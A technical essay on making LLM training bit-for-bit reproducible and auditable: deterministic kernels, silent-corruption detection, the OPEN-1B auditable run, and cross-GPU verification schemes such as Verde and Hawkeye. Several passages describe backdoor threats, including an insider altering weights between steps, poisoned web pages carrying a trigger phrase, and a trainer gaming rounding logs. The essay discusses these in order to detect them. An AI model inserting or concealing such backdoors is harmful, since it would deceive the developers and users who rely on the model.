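The forward pass of attention took the most ingenuity. A GPU can process sequences in waves, with one sequence on each SM. If it has 100 SMs and 110 sequences, the second wave leaves 90 SMs idle. Splitting the last ten sequences among the idle SMs would save time, but it would normally change how their sums are grouped. DeepSeek wrote one kernel for the full waves and another for the last, partly filled wave. The second kernel spreads a sequence over several SMs but adds in the same order as the first, so a token gets the same bits from either.

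DeepSeek also had to control its compiler. The company writes many kernels in the language TileLang, which by default turns off shortcuts that make calculations faster but less accurate. The developers matched TileLang's simplification rules to those of NVIDIA's compiler so that simplifying a formula would not change the bits of its result.

To combine the gradients of the expert layers, each GPU collects the others' contributions and adds them in 32-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek chose this for accuracy, but it also makes the order of addition easier to control than in a sum that passes through many machines. Before sending the gradients, the system rounds them to BF16 partly at random, so repeating a run exactly also requires reproducing those random choices.

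DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead" for the whole set of kernels. It calls the overhead of batch-invariant attention negligible and says its matrix multiplication matches or beats split-K in most major scenarios. It gives no overall percentage, so the claim is hard to compare with other systems. Yang and colleagues cite a loss of about 20 per cent in matrix-multiplication speed against cuBLAS for the earlier batch-invariant kernels. DeepSeek could avoid much of that loss because it designed its kernels around its own model. A smaller developer that depends on NVIDIA's libraries cannot get the same result by changing a setting.

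### Megatron Core and the price of ordered attention

NVIDIA's *Megatron Core*, an open-source library for training models across thousands of GPUs, has a deterministic mode that is closer to such a setting. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to combining NVIDIA's training code with the text-generation engine vLLM, lists the steps. Users turn on the mode, make NCCL always use its ring algorithm, forbid nondeterministic kernels, fix the working memory for cuBLAS and uninstall FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of fast attention kernels.

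Rhyner and colleagues list the overhead of Megatron Core's deterministic mode as 2 per cent, citing a post that NVIDIA engineers published in October 2026. The mode guarantees the same result for repeated runs in one configuration but, according to their comparison, not after a change in the batch size or in how the job divides its work among GPUs. PyTorch's deterministic mode has similar limits. It switches to deterministic operations where they exist and stops with an error where they don't, and Yang and colleagues note that its guarantee applies to one release on one platform.

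Qiang and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown in attention, where FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode slowed the backward pass by up to 37.9 per cent. This mode makes the SMs add their parts of a gradient in a fixed order. The result is compatible with the 2 per cent for Megatron Core because it is the worst case for a single operation, and a training step includes many others. Most of those can be made deterministic with little slowdown. In training, batches are usually large enough to keep every SM busy without split-K, and the forward pass of attention normally completes each sum within one group of threads.

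The slowdown arises mainly because an SM that finishes early has to wait for the SMs before it to add their results. Qiang and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in which n SMs process m attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). Each block of work takes time c to compute and time r to add to the gradient. In a language model, a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so almost half the blocks are empty. FlashAttention-3's schedule still takes about mn(c + r) + (n − 1)r, nearly as long as if every block were full. An ideal schedule would take m(n + 1)(c + r)/2, or roughly half as long.

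Their system, DASH, therefore changes the schedule and keeps the order of addition fixed. One version works through the blocks in reverse, which frees some SMs earlier for the next head. Another staggers the SMs when all the blocks are full. The first SM starts with block 0, the second with block 1 and so on, and each moves to the next block when it finishes, returning to block 0 after the last. No two SMs then need to add to the same part of the gradient at once, so none has to wait.

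On NVIDIA's H800 GPUs, DASH made deterministic attention up to 1.28 times as fast. If that gain applied to the case with the 37.9 per cent loss of speed, the backward pass would still run at about 79 per cent of its non-deterministic speed (0.621 × 1.28). The true figure varies with sequence length and model design.

### Two engines in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires matching results from two programs as well as from two runs. Developers usually generate the model's answers with one engine and train on them with another, because generation produces one token at a time and training processes whole sequences. With the same weights, both engines should compute the same probability for every token, but in practice they split up their sums differently and get slightly different results.

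The training algorithm compares the two probabilities to measure how far the model has changed since it wrote the answer, so it counts rounding differences as changes in the model. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, found that the typical mismatch was 65 to 96 per cent as large as the typical change from one training step. The errors also tend to go in one direction, because the generating engine more often picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does, so they accumulate over a long answer.

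In their test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, ordinary training peaked near step 220 and then collapsed. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 34.3 per cent to 2.2 per cent by step 300. A standard correction, which reweights each token by a capped ratio of its two probabilities, did not prevent the collapse.

One solution is to make both engines add in the same order. Zhang and colleagues arrange every sum as a fixed binary tree, which adds numbers in pairs and then adds the results in pairs, so the grouping is the same on one, two, four or eight GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues list the overhead of that method as 22 to 63 per cent. The slowdown can be much larger if an engine has to give up the settings that make it fast. Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of up to 91 per cent of training throughput for one such system, though this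 was a worst case that included switching off forms of parallelism the system did not support. Sometimes no shared order is possible, because a trainer may divide a long answer among GPUs according to its final length, which is not known while the answer is still being generated.

Unimatch, Zhu and colleagues' system, lets each engine divide the work in its own way but changes the sums so that their order no longer matters. Where possible, it gives each GPU complete entries of a matrix product instead of partial sums for every entry. The GPUs then place their results side by side without adding them.

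When a sum across GPUs is unavoidable, Unimatch first converts the partial results to integers on a common scale. The conversion rounds each number once, but integer addition is exact as long as the total fits, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. For example, the integers 2^24, 1 and 1 always add up to 16,777,218. Choosing the scale is difficult because it must be set before all the numbers exist, and the sum loses precision if the scale is too coarse or may overflow if it is too fine. Each GPU computes the scale from values it already holds.

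With Unimatch, a training step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified engines, and the model kept improving for all 300 steps. These results cover two models of 30 to 35 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-V4.

Matching engines also help a second run reuse the stored tool replies in the hypothetical pipeline above. vLLM's guide combines batch-invariant generation with Megatron's deterministic training so users can repeat reinforcement-learning experiments bit for bit. Its example uses a model with half a billion parameters.

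### Finding chips that calculate wrongly

Once a healthy cluster gives the same bits every time, a different result is evidence of a fault. The most troublesome fault is silent data corruption, which *TrainSDC* (2026) defines as a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without triggering an error signal. GPUs use error-correcting codes to detect damage to stored data, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists these codes among the defences that such faults bypass. For example, if a chip multiplies two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong answer and the codes detect no damage.

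On a single chip the problem is rare, but large training runs give it many opportunities. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that heavy training workloads can activate defects that factory tests would probably miss. It also collects two earlier rates:

- Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption while it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, or about one every nine days.
- Google estimated one event every week or two during the training of Gemini.

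*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives a newer count, from a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors and silent corruption together caused 37 unexpected interruptions, or 5.5 per cent of the total. Some of the 37 may have had causes other than corruption, such as a calculation that overflowed, and the count omits any corruption that nobody noticed. Engineers also cannot judge the damage from the size of the first error, since *TrainSDC* reports that some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates and do lasting harm.

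Deterministic replay is a direct test in which an engineer restores a checkpoint with the same data and random state, repeats one or more steps on another machine and checks whether the results match bit for bit. The team that ran the 32,000-GPU job built a tool that runs a small deterministic training job on each server and compares the resulting checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differs from the others is probably faulty, even if it has never reported an error.

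The choice of machine matters because a chip with a permanent defect may repeat the same mistake and appear consistent. A server with an intermittent fault may calculate correctly during the test. Running more steps makes the test more likely to catch the fault but keeps the server from useful work for longer.

ByteDance's OpGuard narrows the search to a single operation. It records a short fingerprint of the numbers entering and leaving each main operation, compares these with the fingerprints from a reference run, and reports the first difference. It fixes the seeds, data order, library kernels and communication order, but does not require complete determinism. It treats any remaining variation as a possible bug. Over eight months it helped diagnose 20 production bugs in minutes rather than days, and a separate monitoring mode detected more than 21 cases of silent corruption.

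The same comparison could expose tampering. If an attacker altered a gradient as it passed through a network card, a clean repeat of the step would give a different result. Whoever repeats the step needs a genuine checkpoint and a machine that the attacker does not control. OpGuard computes its fingerprints with XOR, a fast operation that compares bits, because it has to keep up with training. With a plain XOR, two changes to the same bit position in different numbers cancel out. That is unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker could arrange it, so a security check would need a cryptographic hash like the ones Gan and Ghodsi compute on the GPU.

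### Why an outsider cannot use the check

Replay inside a cluster helps the cluster's owner, who has the data, code, checkpoints and machines. To repeat V4's training, an outsider would need the same 33 trillion tokens and probably a cluster with the same kind and arrangement of GPUs, because *DeepSeek-V4* does not claim that results would be bitwise identical on other chips. If DeepSeek announced that its own repeat had matched, outsiders would have to trust the claim.

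A match would not prove the owner innocent either, since repeating the run with the same poisoned data or altered code would give the same weights. Outsiders can look for such changes only if the developer publishes the inputs and the run gives the same bits on their own machines. *OPEN-1B* (2026) achieved this, but with kernels that used only about 5 per cent of the hardware's theoretical capacity.

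## OPEN-1B: a training run that outsiders can repeat

OPEN-1B is a language model released in September 2026 to show that outsiders could check a model's training. It has 1.6 billion parameters, about 1.1 billion of them outside the tables that convert between tokens and numbers, and was trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The release includes the full pretraining dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Its audit program can repeat any step on an ordinary CPU, an Apple chip or a consumer NVIDIA GPU.

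The arithmetic comes from RepOps, a library by the machine-learning company Gensyn. According to *Verde* (2025), which introduced it, RepOps lets people who run training jobs on computers they don't control check the results on different hardware. Gensyn has a commercial interest in such checks. In December 2025 it began selling a digital token used to coordinate payments on a network where anyone can supply computing power.

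### How different chips get the same bits

Most of OPEN-1B's matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers. The program scales the weights and the numbers passing between layers, rounds them to whole numbers, multiplies them and adds the products in a 32-bit integer. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, and the longest sum in a forward pass through these layers has 5,632 products, so the total cannot exceed about 92 million, well below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. The sum therefore never overflows or needs rounding, and any chip gets the same total whatever order it adds the products in.

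The rest of the model, including the normalisation steps, the loss and parts of attention, still uses floating-point numbers. For most of these operations, RepOps makes every chip add in the same order. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials in different ways, so RepOps uses correctly rounded versions, which return the floating-point number closest to the true answer.

To divide by a whole number, an ordinary processor rounds the true quotient, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the number's reciprocal, so the answers can differ in the last digit unless the divisor is a power of two. OPEN-1B averages gradients over six machines, so its code multiplies by the same stored reciprocal on every chip.

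RepOps can also run the whole model in 16-bit floating point with a fixed order of addition. The developers chose integers because integer arithmetic made reproducible training 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

The 48 GPUs also need a fixed order for combining their gradients. Within each machine, the program adds the contributions of the eight GPUs in numerical order. It then adds the totals from machines 0 and 1, does the same for machines 2 and 3, combines the two results, and finally adds the combined total from machines 4 and 5. With NVIDIA's NCCL library, the order would depend on the cluster's layout. When the developers repeated one of NCCL's sums on a single device, the results differed by about one part in 100 billion, which is enough to change the hash.

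A single seed determines every random choice. The program calculates each random number from the seed and a position, without needing the previous number, and the order of the documents does not depend on how many GPUs read them. An auditor can therefore start in the middle of the run.

The developers also replaced some human judgement with rules. If a gradient is unusually large, the program skips five updates. This happened twice during the run, and a repeat of the run skips the same updates.

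### One audit

Suppose an auditor wants to check step 43,701. They download the checkpoint for step 43,700 and confirm that its hash matches the published one. The checkpoint is roughly 16 gigabytes because it contains the weights and two running averages for each weight. The auditor needs all three to calculate the next update.

The audit program uses the seed to find the 1,152 passages, each 4,096 tokens long, that the cluster read in that step. It then does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another, processing six small batches of four passages for each GPU and adding up their gradients. It combines the 48 results in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights and hashes the new state. The published hash covers the data, gradients, weights and running averages, so a match confirms all of them for that step.

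A step partway between two checkpoints takes longer to check. The developers published hashes but no checkpoints for steps 43,701 to 43,799, so an auditor checking step 43,750 also has to replay the 49 steps before it. The natural unit of work is therefore the full 100-step interval from one checkpoint to the next.

The original cluster of eight H100s processed about 42,000 tokens a second without hashing. At that rate per GPU, one H100 would need roughly 15 minutes to replay a typical step, 25 hours for an interval and 2.4 years for the whole run. Consumer hardware would be slower, and the auditor cannot switch to faster kernels because they would produce different bits.

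Rhyner and colleagues credit OPEN-1B with identical results on different hardware. But they caution that its developers claim the results hold for any number of devices without reporting a replay on a different number. An audit on one machine would need such a replay to work.

The developers themselves used the hashes to check that the run had resumed correctly after a restart. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and each restart went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, so the team could compare the old and new hashes for those steps. The same comparison would expose an insider who altered a checkpoint and then forced a restart, provided the insider could not also alter the hashes from before the restart.

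### What reproducibility cost

Rhyner and colleagues say that OPEN-1B's method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. The developers' measurements support those figures but exclude the time needed to compute a hash at every step, as the real run did.

| Training software | Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | Tokens per second, 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
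| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

With hashing, the slowdown is about 7.2 times on 8 GPUs and 6.7 times on 48. OPEN-1B took nearly 28 days of active training to process 400 billion tokens, which ordinary PyTorch could have done on the same cluster in about four days. Hashing added about six seconds to each step because the program copied the data to the host's processor before hashing it. The developers want to move hashing to the GPU, as Gan and Ghodsi did for model signing, and expect that to remove nearly all this delay.

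The lower end of the published range, 5.2 times slower, probably understates the slowdown from RepOps. The gap narrows on 48 GPUs mainly because the cluster's slow network slows ordinary PyTorch more. On a faster network, it might stay closer to 6.8 times. The comparison also uses 8-bit arithmetic for one program and 16-bit for the other. When both use 16 bits, RepOps is about 12 times slower on 8 GPUs.

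The slow training limited the quality of the model. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size from the research institute Ai2, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as OPEN-1B. It averages 31.9 on the OPEN-1B developers' main set of benchmarks, while OPEN-1B averages 25.4. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, OLMo 2 1B scores 50.1 and OPEN-1B scores 30.0. OPEN-1B does better on a few tests, including one set of school science questions.

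The 8-bit format may explain part of the gap. The developers also trained the same design on the same data in ordinary 16-bit PyTorch, and the two versions' final losses differed by about 0.2. That corresponds to an average change of roughly 20 per cent in the probability a model gives the correct next token. Training on more tokens might therefore not close the whole gap.

### What spot checks can find

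Few auditors can replay a whole run, so most will replay a sample. Their chance of detecting tampering depends on how much of the run an attacker altered. If one of 1,000 intervals is false, an auditor who replays 100 different intervals at random has a 10 per cent chance of including it, and would have to replay all 1,000 to be certain.

With more false intervals, the chance of finding at least one is 1 minus the chance of missing them all. If ten of 1,000 intervals are false and 100 intervals are replayed, the chance of missing all ten is 900/1,000 × 899/999 and so on for ten terms, or about 35 per cent.

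| Intervals replayed out of 1,000 | One false interval | Ten false intervals | Fifty false intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 500 | 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Spot checks are good at catching a developer who used a secret dataset throughout training, but they are much weaker against a single change, which an attacker has good reason to prefer. Someone with access to the weights could insert a backdoor between two steps and then continue the run honestly from the altered state, so that every later step would match its hash.

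OPEN-1B has about 810 intervals, so if only one interval were false, 100 random replays would have a 12 per cent chance of finding it. Those replays would take a single H100 more than three months. Auditors can improve their odds by replaying parts of the run they have reason to suspect, such as the restarts or any interval between neighbouring checkpoints whose weights differ unusually. The auditor should choose the random part of the sample after the developer has published all the hashes, because a developer who knew the sample in advance could cheat in the other intervals.

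### Dividing the work

Once the checkpoints are public, auditors can check the intervals independently and in any order, and the developers propose that many auditors each certify part of the run. If every interval leads exactly from its starting checkpoint to the next one, the whole chain is sound. With 810 H100s, replaying most intervals would take about a day, and those near the end would take two days because the developers doubled the batch size there.

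The work has to be coordinated. If 810 volunteers each picked an interval at random, many would pick the same ones, and about 37 per cent of the intervals would be missed. A public list of claimed intervals would solve that problem.

A dishonest or lazy auditor can copy the expected hashes, which are public, and report a match without replaying anything. To detect this, a coordinator could ask two auditors for a hash of some intermediate result that the developers did not publish, then compare their answers.

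If two auditors disagree about an interval, a referee can compare the hashes they recorded after each step and replay only the first step where the hashes differ. Finding that step by binary search takes about seven comparisons for 100 steps. The arbitration protocol in *Verde* settles disagreements between compute providers in a similar way, and RepOps exists partly because such a referee needs results that match bit for bit on any hardware. This protects an honest auditor who is outnumbered, but it cannot help with an interval that no honest auditor has checked.

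### Is it "fully auditable"?

OPEN-1B's developers describe it as "fully auditable". A complete replay would show that the published weights follow from the published data and code. If the developers had secretly added documents, changed the weights by hand or run different code, at least one hash would not match.

Outsiders cannot tell from a replay whether the data is clean. The dataset contains about 332 million documents, and two-thirds of its tokens come from DCLM-Baseline, an existing collection of web pages. The developers relied mainly on filters already applied to their four source collections. If an attacker had planted web pages that teach a model to write insecure code after a certain phrase, and those pages had passed the filters, OPEN-1B would have learned from them and every replay would reproduce the backdoor exactly.

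Publication still makes such an attack easier to investigate. The phrase is hard to discover, but anyone who learns it can search the dataset for it and use the seed to work out which training steps read the pages containing it.

A replay also doesn't reveal errors in the code. During an earlier training attempt, the attention code returned a gradient of zero where it should have been nonzero, and the developers noticed only because other gradients slowly grew. A replay of that attempt with the same code would have matched. A replay with malicious code would match too, so someone would have to read and understand the code to find the problem.

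The developers and the auditors both rely on RepOps, so a flaw or backdoor in it could affect the original run and every check in the same way. This is a particular concern because the library is proprietary. SLSA warns about this problem when it requires independent rebuilders. Matching results from an independent library that followed the same arithmetic rules would be much better evidence, especially if its source were public.

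Auditors will also need the right version of the software for as long as they want to check the model. Gensyn changed the exact output of one normalisation kernel in version 0.6.0 of its separate tool for running finished models, so some records made with version 0.5.0 may fail when users check them with version 0.8.0. Gensyn tells users to keep a compatible old version for those records. An auditor of OPEN-1B who used a changed kernel might likewise see a mismatch even if no one had tampered with anything.

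The audit program covers only pretraining. Developers normally turn a pretrained model into an assistant with further training, which may use human ratings, a reward model or outside tools. An outsider would also need those inputs to check the product that people use.

### The case for calling it a reproducible build

OPEN-1B comes close to a reproducible build in the usual sense. It relaxes the requirement for an identical build environment, since an auditor can use a different chip. The auditor can also replay the run in pieces without weakening the result, as long as the pieces cover the whole run.

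In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that open AI models should aim for this standard. Copyleft licences, such as the one used for Linux, require anyone who distributes a program to provide its source code. Hatta says this protects users because they can build the program from the source. With an AI model, however, even if the developer releases the code and data, a user who cannot repeat the training cannot confirm that those inputs produced the weights.

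Current definitions of open AI do not require that confirmation. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The most open class in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework includes the raw data, intermediate checkpoints and logs, but Hatta notes that even this may not let a user rebuild identical weights. He proposes listing all inputs, making training deterministic, and having independent organisations repeat the work and publish the hashes. Small models are the easiest to start with because an ordinary research budget covers retraining them.

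Few developers meet even the weaker definitions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for. Many of these models are open only in that anyone can download the weights.

Some developers publish much more. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that all the information needed to reproduce Marin Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, is public. The European consortium OpenEuroLLM released its nine-billion-parameter model Prelude 9B in December 2026 with code, logs and earlier checkpoints. The data for the main training phase is available, but the data for the final phase is not yet ready (GeekRadar, *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record*, 2026). Such releases let researchers study a run and train a similar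 model. To check the weights exactly, researchers also need the computation to give the same bits on their own machine.

### The objection from frontier developers

The developers of the largest models have reasons not to follow OPEN-1B. They often don't have the right to publish their training data. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens from public and licensed sources, including books and news, and did not use any open-source training datasets for pretraining. A licence to train on a book does not necessarily include permission to give copies to auditors. Feuer says that some newer laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers for later stages of training. Data can also contain personal information, and competitors would learn a great deal from it.

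Speed is the other obstacle. At OPEN-1B's slowdown of 6.7 times, a three-month training run would take about 20 months on the same hardware, by which time the model would be well out of date. Hatta accepts that requiring full reproducibility is unrealistic for a trillion-parameter model at 2026 prices, and that strict rules could favour the largest companies, since they can best afford to comply. He suggests adjusting the requirements to a model's size and letting outsiders rebuild only samples of the run. Sampling makes the audit affordable but leaves a good chance of missing a single altered interval.

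The objection about speed looks less permanent than the one about data. Rhyner and colleagues already report much smaller slowdowns for a newer method that produces bit-identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. Faster arithmetic doesn't help a developer who cannot publish the training data. That developer could show the data to a few chosen auditors under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would then have to trust those auditors.

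## Checking a training run on different chips

An auditor who has a developer's data and code still has to reproduce the training run bit for bit, usually on different hardware. A company might train on thousands of NVIDIA H100s, while a university auditor has a few older GPUs or some AMD chips. *OPEN-1B* handled the hardware differences with integer arithmetic and a slow software library. Other researchers have looked for methods that run closer to the speed of ordinary training.

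In principle, the trainer could prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed recipe, so nobody would need to repeat the training, but such proofs are still far too slow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. The paper's own method took about six seconds on a similar task. It is called "optimistic" because the client accepts the trained model by default, and an auditor repeats the training only if the client suspects a problem.

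### Why a fixed order is not enough

Adding numbers in a fixed order normally gives the same bits every time on one type of GPU, but often gives different bits on another type because of the matrix units that do most of the arithmetic. A matrix unit (NVIDIA calls its version a tensor core) multiplies small blocks of numbers and adds several of the products in a single instruction. Software can fix the order of the instructions, but it cannot control how the unit carries out each one.

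Manufacturers don't document these details, so researchers have to infer them from experiments. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, studied three generations of AMD chips, and Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, studied three of NVIDIA's. Their findings for 16-bit inputs include these differences:

| Chip | How it adds 16 products to a running total | What it does with extra bits |
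|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | Eight at once, then the other eight | Drops them |
| NVIDIA H100 | All sixteen at once | Drops them, but keeps one more bit during the sum than the A100 |
| AMD MI100 | Four at a time | Keeps them all during each sum, then rounds to the nearest number |

One of the *Hawkeye* tests shows the effect with only two numbers. An NVIDIA chip of the A100's generation added 37,748,736 and 3. At this size, a 32-bit floating-point number has to be a multiple of 4, and the closest one to the true sum is 37,748,740. The chip returned 37,748,736 because it drops the extra bits. Based on Khattak and colleagues' description, the MI100 would return 37,748,740. With two numbers there is no order of addition to fix, so no software setting would make the chips agree.

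The first version of RepOps, the library behind OPEN-1B, supported only 32-bit numbers because, according to *Verde*, GPUs follow the common floating-point standard more widely at 32 bits than at 16.

### Recording the close rounding decisions

Results from two GPUs first differ in the last few digits. Srivastava and colleagues' trainer therefore computes each layer in 64-bit numbers and rounds the output to 32 bits. This usually removes the difference, but it fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

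Small differences between chips can change how a result is rounded. Suppose the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001. Rounded to whole numbers, the trainer's result is 2 and the auditor's is 3. If the trainer logs that it rounded down, the auditor can do the same and also get 2.

The auditor shouldn't copy every rounding decision. If the trainer gets 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, while the auditor gets 3.0001, an instruction to round up would produce 4. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its result is close to a boundary, and writes "ignore" otherwise. How close it must be depends on the type of layer, because the results of some layers differ more between GPUs than others.

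The researchers tested this on three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti, with every pair as trainer and auditor. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare. In every pairing, the auditor's model matched the trainer's bit for bit. When they used 64-bit arithmetic and rounding without the log, the models diverged.

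They also had to replace part of PyTorch's random number generation. With the same seed, some GPUs produced different numbers once the program requested more than 40,960 at a time.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the auditor had to correct | About 25 | About 21 |
| Size of the compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
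| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

For ResNet-50, the log has roughly 456 million entries per step, and the auditor needs only about 25 of them. The trainer cannot tell in advance which ones, because that depends on the auditor's GPU. Over the researchers' 100 passes through the data, the logs would take up about 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights take up less than 100 megabytes.

The time figures may understate the cost. Srivastava and colleagues describe the baseline only as training without rounding or disk writes, so it may already include the slower 64-bit arithmetic. *Verde* points out that developers commonly train at lower precision to save memory and computing power, and this method gives up part of that saving. It also objects that nothing guarantees that differences between GPUs will stay within the extra digits. (*Verde* makes the logs look more economical than they are,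 however, because it attributes the GPT-2 result to a version with 1.5 billion parameters.)

A dishonest trainer might also exploit the log. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can work out which decisions the auditor will copy and choose the combination that produces the model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let it insert a backdoor of its choice, since it must still use the agreed data and settings. They also found that changing the GPU moved the final weights by about 1.1 on a standard measure of distance, while changing the order of the training data moved them by about 133. This suggests that the trainer has little control over the final model, but it isn't a proof, and the researchers leave the question open.

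### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, the auditor has to show where the trainer went wrong. Otherwise a dishonest auditor could accuse an honest trainer. Both sides hash the weights at regular checkpoints and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs.

They then run a binary search, as two auditors of OPEN-1B would. They start at the top of the tree and at each level follow the first hash that differs. With 1,024 checkpoints, they reach the first mismatch in ten rounds. A judge can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, which is a single step if they saved a checkpoint at every step. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

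The judge still needs a machine that can hold the whole model. Gensyn's Verde protocol narrows the dispute further, to a single operation.

Two or more compute providers each run the whole job. To avoid hashing a large model at every step, they save only some checkpoints. If their results differ, they rerun the first interval in which the hashes disagree, saving checkpoints closer together, and repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to one step. With 20 checkpoints per round, a provider repeats less than 6 per cent of the run and stores a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. With 100, it repeats about 1 per cent but stores a few terabytes.

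Both providers then list every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, together with hashes of its inputs and outputs. A referee looks for the first entry that differs and settles the dispute in one of these ways:

- If the entries name different operations, the referee checks which one belongs in the model the client specified.
- If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation, where the two providers still agreed.
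- If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats the operation.

*Verde* estimates that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, so a client with a modest computer could act as referee.

The providers need much more compute because at least two of them have to run the full training job, and they must use RepOps so that their results match bit for bit. In single-GPU tests, RepOps made 32-bit training of a Llama model with about a billion parameters take 67 per cent longer on an A100. On an older T4, training took nearly five times as long.

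Verde guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. Providers could still make the same mistake without colluding, for example if they all rent machines in one data centre.

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that the company already uses Verde in Judge, a service that lets outsiders verify an AI model's judgements. That is a much smaller task than training a large model. To avoid running every training job twice, Gensyn proposes that a second provider replay one randomly chosen interval, and that a provider caught cheating pay a penalty far larger than its fee for the job. The penalty should deter a provider that wants to save money, but it may not deter an attacker who values a backdoor more than the lost deposit.

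### Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on another processor

Rounding logs and RepOps both change how the trainer computes. Hawkeye instead lets the trainer use the GPU's normal arithmetic and has the auditor imitate it. Its simulators run on an ordinary processor and return the same bits as an NVIDIA tensor core.

Badash and colleagues worked out the arithmetic by feeding the chips chosen inputs. To find out which products a chip adds together, they gave one group large values that cancel out and gave everything else tiny values. The tiny values survive if the chip adds up the group on its own first, but any tiny value included in the same addition is lost because it is too small relative to the large ones. By trying every possible group, they found that chips of the A100's generation first add eight products to the running total. Other tests showed how many bits the chip keeps, when it drops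 bits and how it handles numbers close to zero.

The simulators cover NVIDIA's Ampere (which includes the A100), Hopper (the H100) and Ada Lovelace generations. They handle the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 and the 8-bit format FP8. They matched the hardware in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices and also reproduced products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) adds models of the older V100 and the newer B200. Khattak and colleagues also modelled AMD chips from the MI100 to the MI300X and checked each model against the hardware on 10 million random inputs.

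Random tests are strong evidence, but they could miss an unusual case. An earlier study concluded that the MI100 keeps three extra bits when it lines up numbers for addition, but Khattak and colleagues found that it loses no bits. An auditor with the wrong model of the chip's arithmetic might accuse an honest trainer.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, Hawkeye took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Badash and colleagues consider this tolerable because an auditor needs to reproduce a computation only once. But by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a training step the size of OPEN-1B's involves as much work as about 220,000 of these multiplications, and one M4 Pro would need roughly four months to replay it. The researchers suggest a GPU version could be faster, but they haven't built one.

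Hawkeye also covers only part of a training step. Badash and colleagues leave attention, convolutions and multi-GPU training to future work, and have not yet put the simulators into a complete model. The auditor must also know how the trainer's software divided each large multiplication into small ones. Yang and colleagues supplied some of this information by reconstructing the order of addition in NVIDIA's closed cuBLAS library. They matched its results bit for bit on the H100, GB200 and GB300, except where a bug they found in cuBLAS interfered.

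*Hawkeye* reports that the same short multiplication gives 0 on an NVIDIA L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, but later finds that both chip generations add numbers in the same way. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the software that called the tensor cores. The trainer needs deterministic software even with a perfect simulator of the chip, because the simulator can't recover the order of additions if the software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

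Hawkeye may be most useful at the end of a dispute, when Verde has left the referee with only one operation to repeat. Spending a minute or so on a matrix multiplication is reasonable at that point. Two providers with the same type of GPU could then use its normal arithmetic, and the referee would not need to own that type of GPU.

### Proving that a sum needed no rounding

The order of additions and the chip's vendor affect a sum only when the chip rounds. CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues introduced in November 2026, checks during training whether a result could have involved any rounding. If rounding was impossible, every suitable chip must get the same answer, whatever order it adds the numbers in.

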